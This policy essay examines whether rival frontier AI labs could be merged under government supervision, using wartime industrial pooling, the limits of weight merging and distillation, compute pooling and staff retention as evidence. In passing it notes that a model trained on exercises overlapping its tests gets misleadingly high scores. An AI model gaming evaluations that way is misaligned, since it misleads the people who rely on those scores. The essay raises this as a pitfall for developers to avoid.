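This last example is weaker than it seems, because Goodrich's version relied on a type of catalyst that the German chemist Karl Ziegler discovered in 1953. Nobody could have made it that way much earlier, whoever owned the plants. The cold rubber example is also less clear-cut than Solo suggests, because chemists at the University of Minnesota worked on low-temperature methods with government money, and the government paid for much of the later testing and development. Companies outside the pool also had an advantage, because they could follow what it published and concentrate on the most profitable gaps.

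The favourable accounts mostly praise the programme's wartime work, whereas Solo mainly criticises the ten years afterwards. An American Chemical Society plaque in Akron, reproduced in the Historical Marker Database's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945*, celebrates the companies' "unique spirit of technical cooperation" in getting a usable rubber into mass production. That is a fair description of 1942 to 1945. Morris (2017), a history of the research programme, reaches a view close to Solo's. It judges the programme a failure overall and concludes that government programmes are much better at improving existing products than at creating new ones.

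Neither book proves that a single organisation cannot invent. Solo thought there had been hardly any government control, so he did not blame it. Officials had handed out money through committees on which the recipients sat, and nobody's career depended on the results. He wanted a technically competent authority that could reward success and drop the failures. A supervised developer could be built to do this, but it would have to do so deliberately, since it would have no competitor to expose its failures.

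### Selling the rubber plants

The government meant to sell the plants after the war but found few buyers for the main ones. Companies pressed to end the sharing agreements, and the last agreement lapsed in 1952. The companies could then keep some discoveries to themselves while still running plants for the government. In 1955 the government sold most of the remaining plants for about $285 million, largely to oil, chemical and tyre companies.

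Solo had expected the companies already running the plants to have an advantage. They had the trained staff and often the neighbouring refinery, and they knew which improvements they were holding back. A 1950 report for President Truman had proposed limiting how much any company could buy and giving small firms easier terms. Congress and the next administration dropped most of these protections.

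Canada instead turned its wartime rubber plant into Polymer Corporation, a state-owned company with its own board and staff that had to support itself from sales. Polymer made a profit, paid dividends to the Treasury and developed several of the improvements that the American pool missed. It is the closest of these cases to a supervised developer. But it had to compete abroad for customers, and Solo thought that one such company running the entire American industry would have had too much monopoly power.

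### Contracting for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had no existing industry to pool, because nobody made plutonium or enriched uranium commercially. The army had to create the factories and find companies to run them. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, appealed to the patriotism of executives at DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman and dozens of other firms, according to the Nuclear Museum.

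DuPont agreed to build and run the reactors and chemical plants that would produce plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state. The Nuclear Museum says it did so after President Roosevelt personally called the company's president. Critics had called DuPont a war profiteer ever since it made a fortune from gunpowder in the First World War, so it asked for only its costs and a fee of one dollar, with all patents going to the government. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that DuPont promised to stay out of the bomb business afterwards. The dollar was a legal formality, but the rest of the contract was worth a lot to DuPont because the government also agreed to cover its losses if something went wrong with the untried technology.

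The other main operators took ordinary fees. Union Carbide received $75,000 a month to run a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers. Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, ran a second plant there that used giant magnets instead. Other companies designed and built the plants, so one factory could involve half a dozen contractors. DuPont assigned its share of the work to its existing explosives department, according to SNAC, an archive directory. Each contractor also kept running its normal business.

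Groves also pursued several technical methods at once, because he could not tell which would work. By 1945 uranium was passing from one Oak Ridge plant to the next, and each plant enriched it a little further. One organisation with enough money can therefore preserve some of the variety that people value in competition. This partly answers Thierer's worry that officials will bet on the wrong approach, though Groves was choosing among a handful of methods for making a known substance, and he had almost no budget limit.

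For security, he divided the work into compartments. People were to learn only what they needed for their own jobs. Most of the operators at Oak Ridge did not know they were working on a bomb. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the senior staff because they could not solve the problems otherwise.

Compartmentalizing information could be dangerous. Visiting physicists from Los Alamos discovered that workers at Oak Ridge were planning to store enriched uranium in quantities that might have started a chain reaction. Nobody had told the workers about this risk because the information was secret. A merged AI lab that compartmentalized its staff to protect model weights would need to make sure that the people running a system still heard about its faults.

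The project employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, about two-thirds of them in construction. It had cost nearly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than four-fifths of that, and Los Alamos for only about 4 percent. DuPont left Hanford in 1946, shortly before the Atomic Energy Commission took over the project, but it did not keep its promise for long. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that the company later agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant, again for a fee of one dollar.

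### How much of this would work for AI?

| | Aircraft patents, from 1917 | Bombers, 1941–45 | Synthetic rubber, 1941–55 | Atomic bomb, 1942–46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies shared | Patents | Designs and tools | Patents, some know-how and research | Tasks, under army direction |
| Who owned the plants | The companies | The companies and the government | The government | The government |
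| What persuaded them | Orders, and a threat to take the patents | Orders, costs and a fee | A guaranteed buyer, costs and a fee | Patriotism, costs and cover against losses |
| How it ended | Antitrust case, 1975 | Cancelled orders, 1945 | Sale of the plants, 1955 | Handover to a civilian commission, 1947 |

The government did not merge the companies in any of these cases. It did not need to, because it could specify each product and divide production among contractors. Frontier AI has no finished design like the B-17 to share among companies. The companies are competing over how to build the next model, and a supervised developer would make that decision instead of them.

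War made it much easier to ask companies to cooperate. The aircraft makers began negotiating two weeks before the United States declared war in 1917, and the rubber companies signed twelve days after Pearl Harbor. Refusing would have looked unpatriotic, and the government could threaten to seize plants. The fighting with Iran in 2026 has not put American companies under comparable pressure to cooperate. A serious AI accident might, although companies would then argue about who was to blame as well as how to help.

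The government's strongest inducement in wartime was its spending, and this is where AI differs most from the precedents. The government was the only customer for plutonium, and it bought nearly all the bombers and synthetic rubber. The AI labs sell mainly to businesses and the public, and private investors have paid for most of their data centres. The labs would welcome a Pentagon contract, but none would give up its other customers for it. The wartime companies also gave up little by joining. DuPont could lend its engineers to the army and still sell nylon, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would hand over almost everything they have. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position.

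A patent pool would achieve little among labs that rely on secrecy. The rubber agreements are a better model because they also tried to share know-how, but their record is not encouraging. Solo says that the exchange worked well among the few big tyre companies, but that newcomers could ask only for information they already knew existed.

One difficulty in comparing AI with the atomic bomb is that AI began in private companies, as a column in Mint stresses. That difference matters less for pooling than it seems, because private companies had also started the rubber industry. The government took over the financing and ownership of new rubber plants within months, but it could not take over the companies' expertise quickly.

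In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts that the nuclear comparison highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, since an American president can order a nuclear strike alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. But she objects that a nuclear weapon does its damage when its owner uses it, while a released model does its damage later, through other people who use it to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. The army could control the bomb by keeping it, but a supervised developer that sold its models would have to monitor what millions of customers did with them. If it kept the models secret, it would give up most of the benefits and revenue. Merging the labs would also leave fewer people making the release decisions that worry Gibbons, so it would help only if several people had to agree to each one.

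The wartime pools also differed in purpose, since all of them existed to make more of something, sooner. Gibbons and many supporters of consolidation want the government to gain time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. These precedents are therefore much better evidence for a project that races China than for one that holds the technology back.

The closest wartime example of restraint comes from the car industry. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, and the manufacturers complied without merging. They had military orders to fill their factories, and they knew the ban applied equally to all of them and would end with the war. A government that wanted the labs to stop training larger models could apply a ban equally, but it would have to find them other paid work and say when, or on what evidence, they could start again.

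## Could rival labs' models, code and computers be combined?

A supervised developer could pool the labs' data, tests and much of their computing power, but it would have to choose one lab's model and training code to build on. Boeing could give Douglas the drawings of a finished bomber, whereas merged labs would have several different models, each built with its own code and often for its own kind of chip. The developer could still use the other models to help train the one it chose.

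### What each lab would bring

| Asset | What it includes | What a merged developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Finished models and saved copies from earlier in training | Choose one model to build on and use the others as teachers |
| Training code | Programs that spread a run over thousands of chips and recover when some fail | Choose one lab's code and rewrite the best parts of the others to fit |
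| Data | Web text, licensed books and news, human ratings, customers' conversations | Add together, after removing duplicates and checking licences |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Practice tasks that a program can mark automatically | Add together, after connecting them to the chosen code |
| Evaluation tools | Tests of ability and of dangerous behaviour | Add together, but set new pass marks |
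| Clusters | Chips, power supplies and networks | Add together for separate jobs; rebuild links and software for one large run |
| Customer services | Chatbots, programming interfaces, safety filters, business accounts | Run separately at first, then rebuild around the new model |

The labs have all collected much of the same public web, so combining four labs' data would yield less than four times as much as one lab has. The gain would come mainly from private material, but some publishers' licences may not cover a new owner.

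Practice tasks may be the best thing to pool. A coding exercise that Anthropic wrote for Claude can also train Gemini, once engineers have connected it to Google's code. But one lab's exercise may be nearly identical to another lab's test, and a model that has practised on a test will get a misleadingly high score. The developer would have to compare the pooled exercises with the tests before using either.

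### Why two labs' weights cannot be averaged

For example, two toy networks, A and B, might both correctly subtract their second input from their first. In model A, neuron 1 copies the first input and the output adds it, while neuron 2 copies the second input and the output subtracts it. Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. If an engineer averages the models' weights position by position, each neuron computes the average of the two inputs, and the output weights of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the combined network outputs zero whatever the input.

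Real models have the same problem on a huge scale, because chance largely determines which neuron does which job. Researchers measure the damage as a "loss barrier", which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) explains as the rise in a model's errors as its weights move in a straight line towards another model's. Reordering one model's neurons to match the other's can shrink the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that large pretrained models can be connected in this way, so averaging independently trained models is possible in principle.

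But reordering needs two models with matching layouts, which rival labs' models almost certainly don't have. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, give three reasons why averaging across model families fails. The families differ in the number and size of their layers, so many weights have no counterpart. Even layers that do the same job may represent information differently. And when engineers combine several models, the quirks of each can add up instead of cancelling out.

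Tokenisers also make it harder to combine models by averaging their weights. A tokeniser cuts text into numbered pieces before the model processes it, and each lab makes its own list of pieces. Piece 5,000 might be "cat" in one model and a bracket in another, so averaging the two sets of weights for piece 5,000 would produce nonsense.

### What merging achieves within one family

Merging works much better between versions of the same model. Engineers train one copy of a base model on medicine, say, and another on code. They then add both sets of changes to the base:

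merged model = base + (medical copy − base) + (coding copy − base)

Because both copies started from the same weights, a given neuron still does roughly the same job in each.

Even then, the gains can be small. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tried six merging methods on four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 12 public variants of each, which different people had trained for different purposes. On 16 standard tests, only the simple addition described above reliably improved on the originals, generally by less than 1 percent on average.

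Researchers have had some success combining models from different families, but only with narrow skills, which is far short of combining Claude with Gemini. Chen and colleagues transferred skills such as finding names in text from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, to Meta's Llama. The resulting model averaged about 71 out of 100 on a common accuracy measure, compared with 78 for a Llama model trained directly on the tasks and 84 for the original Qwen specialists. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) blended Qwen models of different sizes without any training, but found that a blend that helped on one task could hurt on another.

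### Teaching one model with the others

Distillation avoids the mismatch because it copies a model's behaviour rather than its weights. In the version that several developers used in 2026, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates the probability it would have given each successive piece of text. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Developers have used distillation to combine many specialist models into one. *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve. Those twelve teachers had 250 billion parameters each and could not all fit on the chips at once, so engineers kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded each one when it was needed to train the student. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy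 Distillation* (2026).

These developers were combining their own specialists, which is easier than combining rivals' models. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), for instance, uses specialists with the same architecture and tokeniser as the student. It notes that a teacher's guidance is harder to use when teacher and student favour different next pieces of text. Models from different labs are likely to differ in this way, and if their tokenisers also differ, the teacher's probabilities refer to pieces that the student doesn't use.

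A merged developer could instead have the teachers write full answers and train the student on the text. This works between almost any two models. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models this way in January 2025, using answers from its own R1. But the student gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes, as *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* points out.

Distillation would help the chosen model most where another lab's model is better. It could produce a single model with roughly the combined strengths of today's models, but probably not the next generation, which would take a new training run on the pooled data and practice tasks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the most capable systems take months to train and use a large fraction of a company's compute during that time. Until the new model was ready, the developer could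 keep all the old models running and send each request to whichever handled it best.

### Three kinds of chip

Nvidia, Google and Amazon make most of the chips that the leading American labs train on, and each company's chips need different software. Engineers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA system. A compiler called XLA translates programs for Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium chips use a package called Neuron. General-purpose tools hide some of these differences, but labs get much of their speed from routines hand-tuned for one kind of chip. Engineers would have to rewrite those routines for another kind.

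Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so one organisation can manage all three. But in September 2025 the company explained that three bugs had worsened Claude's answers for weeks, and one of them involved the compiler for Google's chips.

A merged developer could train a model on its largest group of compatible chips and serve customers from the rest. Reinforcement learning is also easy to divide, because much of the work is generating attempts at practice tasks, which separate machines can do with little communication. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines this way for one model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

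### Training across distant sites

The labs' chips are also physically far apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that in December 2025 the world had Nvidia, Google and Amazon AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. The largest site had about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total.

In ordinary training, all the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. Companies can do this across several sites if the links between them are fast enough. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart, and said training ran at about 96 percent of its single-site speed.

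Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a much larger training run, spread across 23 sites that use 10 gigawatts between them and are joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. Each step would take about five seconds of computing and at most a quarter of a second of communication, so the run would last no more than 5 percent longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. But the calculation assumes purpose-built sites that all use Nvidia chips. A merged developer would have to lay cable between sites that rivals had chosen separately, and get permits in several states.

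DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing only the overall change. A central program then averages the changes from all the sites. Averaging fails between rival labs' models, but it works here because all the copies start from the same weights and repeatedly return to shared weights before they drift far apart.

The efficiency loss from splitting training across groups of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI, drawing on 2025 research, says that going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. But Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with eight groups did about as well on standard tests as models trained the usual way. The two findings may be compatible, since cutting the compute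 by a third might lower test scores only slightly.

Google's method also handles chip failures better than conventional training does. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for the conventional method. Google also mixed two generations of its TPUs in one training run without the slower chips slowing down the faster ones, but it did not mix TPUs with Nvidia or Amazon chips.

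These models are much smaller than frontier models. One of Google's main tests trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion pieces of text, which takes about 3 × 10²² operations by the usual formula. Epoch's estimates imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, more than 10,000 times as much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, says that Google's method also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, but that is still far from the frontier.

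### How much is the pooled compute worth?

Suppose four labs each have 100 units of compute and use half of it to serve customers. One lab alone can put 50 units into its largest training run, and the four together can put in 200. Epoch says the compute used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.86 years, so the gain from pooling would equal about ten months of growth.

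This assumes that the labs are equal, that all their spare chips can work on one run without loss, and that the trend continues. The table relaxes the second assumption using Epoch's factor of 1.5, and then shows the result if customers also need more compute than before.

| Case | Units for the largest run | Multiple of one lab | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab alone | 50 | 1 | 0 |
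| Four labs, no losses | 200 | 4 | 10.3 |
| Four labs; spreading the run over sites wastes a third | 133 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Same waste; customers need 250 units instead of 200 | 100 | 2 | 5.2 |

Serving customers reduces the multiple only if the merged developer needs a larger share of its chips for them than a lab on its own does. That might happen if it has to run four old families of models while it moves everyone to a new one.

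Incompatible chips may matter less than they seem to, because they could serve customers instead of joining the training run. If one lab's 100 units served half of the customers, the other three labs could serve the rest and still have 200 units left for training. The developer would need to adapt its models to run on the incompatible chips, but that is easier than training on a mixture of chips.

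An unequal split of compute between the labs would matter more. If the leader already had 40 percent of the pooled total, pooling would give it only 2.5 times the compute it had before, worth about seven months.

The gain also comes only once. If the merger delayed the next big training run by six months, that would use up more than half of the ten months gained. A developer meant to slow AI down could use the extra compute for testing instead of training.

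### Google Brain and DeepMind

The only large precedent is a merger within one company. On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it would combine Brain, its own AI research team, with DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, took charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind.

Brain and DeepMind had been duplicating each other's work. Brain had a large language model called PaLM, while DeepMind had one called Chinchilla and a chatbot called Sparrow. Each also maintained its own programming library for building neural networks, Flax at Brain and Haiku at DeepMind. By July 2023 the merged unit was recommending Flax for new projects and only maintaining Haiku. Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023 and trained a new model, Gemini, rather than trying to blend the old language models.

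The first Gemini models came out on 6 December 2023, seven and a half months after the announcement, and the largest, Ultra, followed in February 2024. Google reported that Ultra beat the best published results, many of them from OpenAI's GPT-4, on 30 of 32 tests. The reorganisation took longer than building the models, as Google moved more of its model-building teams into the unit in April 2024 and the team behind the Gemini app that October.

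Gemini is good evidence that two large groups can drop overlapping projects and produce a competitive model within a year, but only weak evidence that merging made them faster. Nobody knows what either group would have released alone, and press reports said they had begun working together on Gemini before the merger. The two groups also had the same owner, used the same TPUs and built their two libraries on the same programming system. OpenAI and Google would start with none of these advantages.

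### The compute transfer in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, describes a much faster consolidation. In one of its two endings, a fictional leading lab called OpenBrain slows down in late 2027 to make its AI safer, and a Chinese rival starts to catch up. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five main trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The Act's text supports moving the compute much better than closing the projects.

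OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. This 2.5-fold increase equals about seven months of progress at the growth rate Epoch gives, or just under four months if spreading the work over many sites wasted a third of the compute.

The scenario avoids some of the mistakes that a simpler plan would make. American companies have 70 percent of the world's compute, and OpenBrain, which starts with 20 percent, acquires another 30. It leaves out the other 20 percent because those chips are in small clusters, do critical work or would be too hard to gather and secure. This is a more cautious assumption than a full merger of everyone's chips. OpenBrain also builds its next system on one of its own earlier models instead of trying to combine its rivals' models.

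The political assumptions are generous. The rival chief executives accept token payments and bring no lawsuits in return for places in the merged project. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, a co-author says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and thought specific hypotheses were useful even when a particular one was unlikely.

The hardest part of the story to believe is that OpenBrain benefits from the extra compute only about a month after the deal. By then AI systems do all of the AI research, so they could presumably also rewrite the code for unfamiliar chips. A merger with less capable AI would depend much more on the engineers who built each cluster, and some of them might have left.

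## Would the researchers stay, and what would leave with them?

A government can take a lab's chips and weights, but it can't ordinarily make the staff come to work. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and judges don't order people to fulfil employment contracts. Congress has balked at using the military draft instead. When Truman asked in May 1946 for power to conscript striking railway workers into the army, the House agreed the same day, but the Senate rejected the request 70 to 13.

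The DPA's exemption for employment contracts has a small gap. In the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the exemption applies to priority orders but not to the power to allocate "services", a word Congress added in 1991. A president's lawyers might argue that this lets him assign a research team to the leading lab. At most, the assignment would bind the team's employer, and the researchers could still resign.

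### What a leaver may use elsewhere

California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and immediately join Anthropic. The main exception is that someone who sells a stake in a business may validly promise not to compete with the buyer. The supervised developer could therefore demand that promise from founders and large shareholders when it bought them out. Courts have refused to apply the exception to an employee who had to buy shares only so that his employer could bind him. If the companies were seized rather than bought, nobody would sign a sale, so there would be no promise to enforce. English courts are more willing to uphold non-competes, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some London leavers idle on full pay for up to a year.

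Trade-secret law bars departing researchers from taking files or using specific secrets, but not from using their general skill and experience. Some states also let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California rejects that argument. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that merely possessing a secret isn't misappropriation there.

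xAI has tested these limits. In summer 2025 eight of its engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession, and xAI claimed that one of them, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire code base to a personal cloud account. It won an order keeping Li out of OpenAI until it had confirmed the deletion of its material, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. That success weakened xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, because Li never worked there and so could not have put anything to use. Judge Lin, who also heard Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without leave to amend. She held that asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

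Even a well-founded claim of theft would be hard to prove, because engineers can't easily trace a model's abilities back to one stolen file. A rival's speed can serve as indirect evidence. In 2019 WeRide, a self-driving company, won an injunction against a rival that its former chief executive had founded. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have independently developed what the rival demonstrated ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day.

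A government-backed developer could do more than a private company to stop departing researchers from sharing its methods. If the government classified its training methods, a researcher who left and disclosed them could go to prison. Classification would not normally cover what researchers had learned at a private lab before the merger, unless Congress made such knowledge secret by default, as it did for nuclear weapons in 1946.

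### How many would go?

The best numbers come from ordinary takeovers. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used Census records to compare workers who joined a company through an acquisition with workers the same company hired directly in the same year. The sample covers 3,700 young high-tech companies acquired between 1990 and 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million direct hires. Kim left out founders and the earliest employees, and matched workers by earnings, age and sex. By the following year, 34 percent of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12 percent of the direct hires. The gap then narrowed. At those rates, a merged lab with 2,000 acquired researchers would lose 680 of them in the first year, compared with 240 if it had hired them directly.

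Kim argues that acquired workers leave because they never chose the buyer. More of them left when the start-up was more entrepreneurial than its buyer, which Kim measured by how often people who had previously left each firm joined young companies. The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were not especially likely to leave until the second year, perhaps because they were waiting for their shares to vest. Companies that repeatedly bought start-ups got better at keeping people.

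The records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, although Kim counted only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters. Applying the figures to AI labs is a bigger problem, because a dissatisfied engineer in this sample could choose among many other employers. After a full consolidation, all the frontier work would be in one place, which would give ambitious researchers a reason to stay that Kim's acquired workers did not have.

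OpenAI's staff had more leverage over their board in November 2023 because another company was ready to hire them. Within days of the board dismissing Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had promised them all jobs and had the chips they needed for their work. Many also stood to lose money, because the crisis threatened a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so it is unclear how many would have left, but the letter helped to force out most of the board. The staff of a single seized lab could make the same threat, whereas the staff of five labs merged at once could do so only if the government left a company like Microsoft outside the merger.

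Bidding for researchers has since become much fiercer. In 2025 Meta offered some of them packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. It also invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, in a deal that brought over Scale's chief executive to run Meta's new lab. Yet the economist Tyler Cowen, in his blog post *Germany fact of the day sentence to ponder* (2026), quotes Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm, who point out that Meta is still failing to catch up despite spending more on chips this year than Germany spends on defence. In the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, attributes this to how well researchers work together, since a company can hire star researchers and still not have an effective team.

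Other researchers have set up on their own, and well-known ones can evidently raise a lot of money without a product to sell. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 independent research labs founded in two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised about $8 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by its former technology chief Mira Murati, has raised $2 billion. If the total includes both in full, the other 27 raised just under $500 million each on average.

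### Pay, passports and principles

A takeover could cancel unvested shares worth many times a researcher's salary, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. Nationality would be a harder problem than pay, as the June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5 showed. According to a Reuters report reproduced in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026), Anthropic said the government had used export controls to make it cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, which Cowen's *A Dangerous Turn in AI* calls the only practical way to comply.

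*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post from two weeks later, raised the concern that Anthropic's foreign employees might stay locked out even after American customers got the model back. It mentions estimates that they make up 30 to 70 percent of the staff, a range too wide to plan with. The think tank MacroPolo has better data for the whole field. Of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

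Normally only citizens can hold a full American security clearance, so a green card would satisfy the export rules but not the requirements for classified work. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on immigrants such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. It also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. But excluding people can also harm security. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. The United States prevented him from leaving for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

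Some researchers would object to the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the Pentagon contract lapse. A merger would also reunite Anthropic's founders with OpenAI, which they left partly over safety. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making AI follow human intentions, to be the first to resign from a lab under government pressure, because they have strong convictions and can afford to leave. The supervised developer would then have fewer of the people best placed to warn it about a dangerous model.

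The developer's purpose would affect who left. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the AI race, called for more coordination between companies and governments. A developer set up to slow the race might keep people like him and lose those who joined a lab to build things quickly.

### What it would take to keep them

| Measure | Benefit | Cost |
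|---|---|---|
| A private contractor employs the staff, as at Los Alamos | Pay can exceed civil-service scales | On many contracts the government reimburses pay only up to a cap, about $670,000 a person in 2025, unless an agency makes an exception for scarce specialists |
| Retention shares | Replace lost equity for people who stay | Give staff a reason to push for early releases, and may only postpone departures until the shares vest |
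| Separate unclassified teams | Foreign staff can keep working | Colleagues who need to compare results cannot |
| Old teams and managers stay in place for a year or two | People keep their colleagues and habits | Delays most of the gains from merging |

According to the Cairo Review, the United States is more likely to treat the labs like defence contractors, with private ownership and security clearances, than to own them outright. That would ease the pay problem but not the nationality problem.

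Paying researchers to stay would cost little compared with buying the companies. Promising 2,000 researchers $10 million each over four years, and 200 of them another $100 million each, would cost $40 billion, or 2 percent of the roughly $2 trillion that three of the labs might cost. Voters might object to the payments. The payments also might not work, because many core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and, according to jhallard, care more about the mission and interesting problems than about another million.

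Staff who stayed might also do less. In jhallard's thought experiment, a lab delivers the model the government has forced it to make, but takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start producing paperwork to protect themselves from blame. Nobody has measured this effect in an AI lab, but it is plausible, and a contract could do little to prevent it.

### Where the know-how would go

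Much of a lab's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its people have never written it down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and all those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working laser. Training a frontier model seems to be similar, since researchers often rely on judgement to choose settings and can't always explain why an experiment worked.

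A government that held a lab's code might still be unable to repeat its success, while the researchers who left might repeat it without the code. *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, Recruiting News Network, 2024) reports that many employees who leave after an acquisition start companies, some of which compete with the buyer. It also reports that after the drug company Eli Lilly bought Hybritech, a San Diego biotech firm, most of the senior managers left, and former staff founded rivals such as Amylin and IDEC.

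If Congress banned private frontier training, researchers who left the developer and wanted to keep training frontier models would have to work abroad. Paris already has Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in 2023. A researcher without chips could also publish the developer's methods. The developer could sue over its trade secrets, but a court couldn't make the published methods secret again.

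### How quickly could leavers rebuild?

A large enough group of departing researchers would remember most of what it needed, so its progress would depend mainly on chips. British physicists came home from Los Alamos knowing a great deal about the bomb. But Britain had no plutonium, and its first test came nearly six years after it decided to build a bomb.

AI companies have moved faster when they could buy what they needed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022. xAI, founded in March 2023, had a modest model within eight months and one close to the frontier in about two years.

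As a rough calculation, suppose a new team with less money spends $500 million on one training run and rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That buys 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, somewhat less than Epoch's figure for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If the compute used in frontier training has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs in December 2026 use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the team is about 19 months behind. Better methods would make up some of the gap, but hiring and setting up would take several months.

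A legal limit on computation would widen the gap far more than a shortage of money would. If private training runs had to stay below 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which Sanders's bill counts a model as large, the same calculation gives a gap of nearly four years. A foreign government could close most of that gap by offering the team its own data centre.

### Could a state manage without the staff?

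Staff can leave, which gives them some power over anyone who takes control of a lab. In 2026 people disagreed about how long that power would last. Cowen, who discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, listed limits on what the government can do to the labs. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, replied that automated research could let a state run a lab without its staff. Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher, answered that nobody would then be left to object.

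Curran's scenario has not happened, but it is closer than it was at the start of the year. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" the same month, but a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported a test in which AI agents did all the engineering on questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results.

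A government that lost most of a lab's researchers today could probably keep the existing models running and make modest improvements. It would have much more trouble deciding what to try next or noticing that a promising result was wrong.

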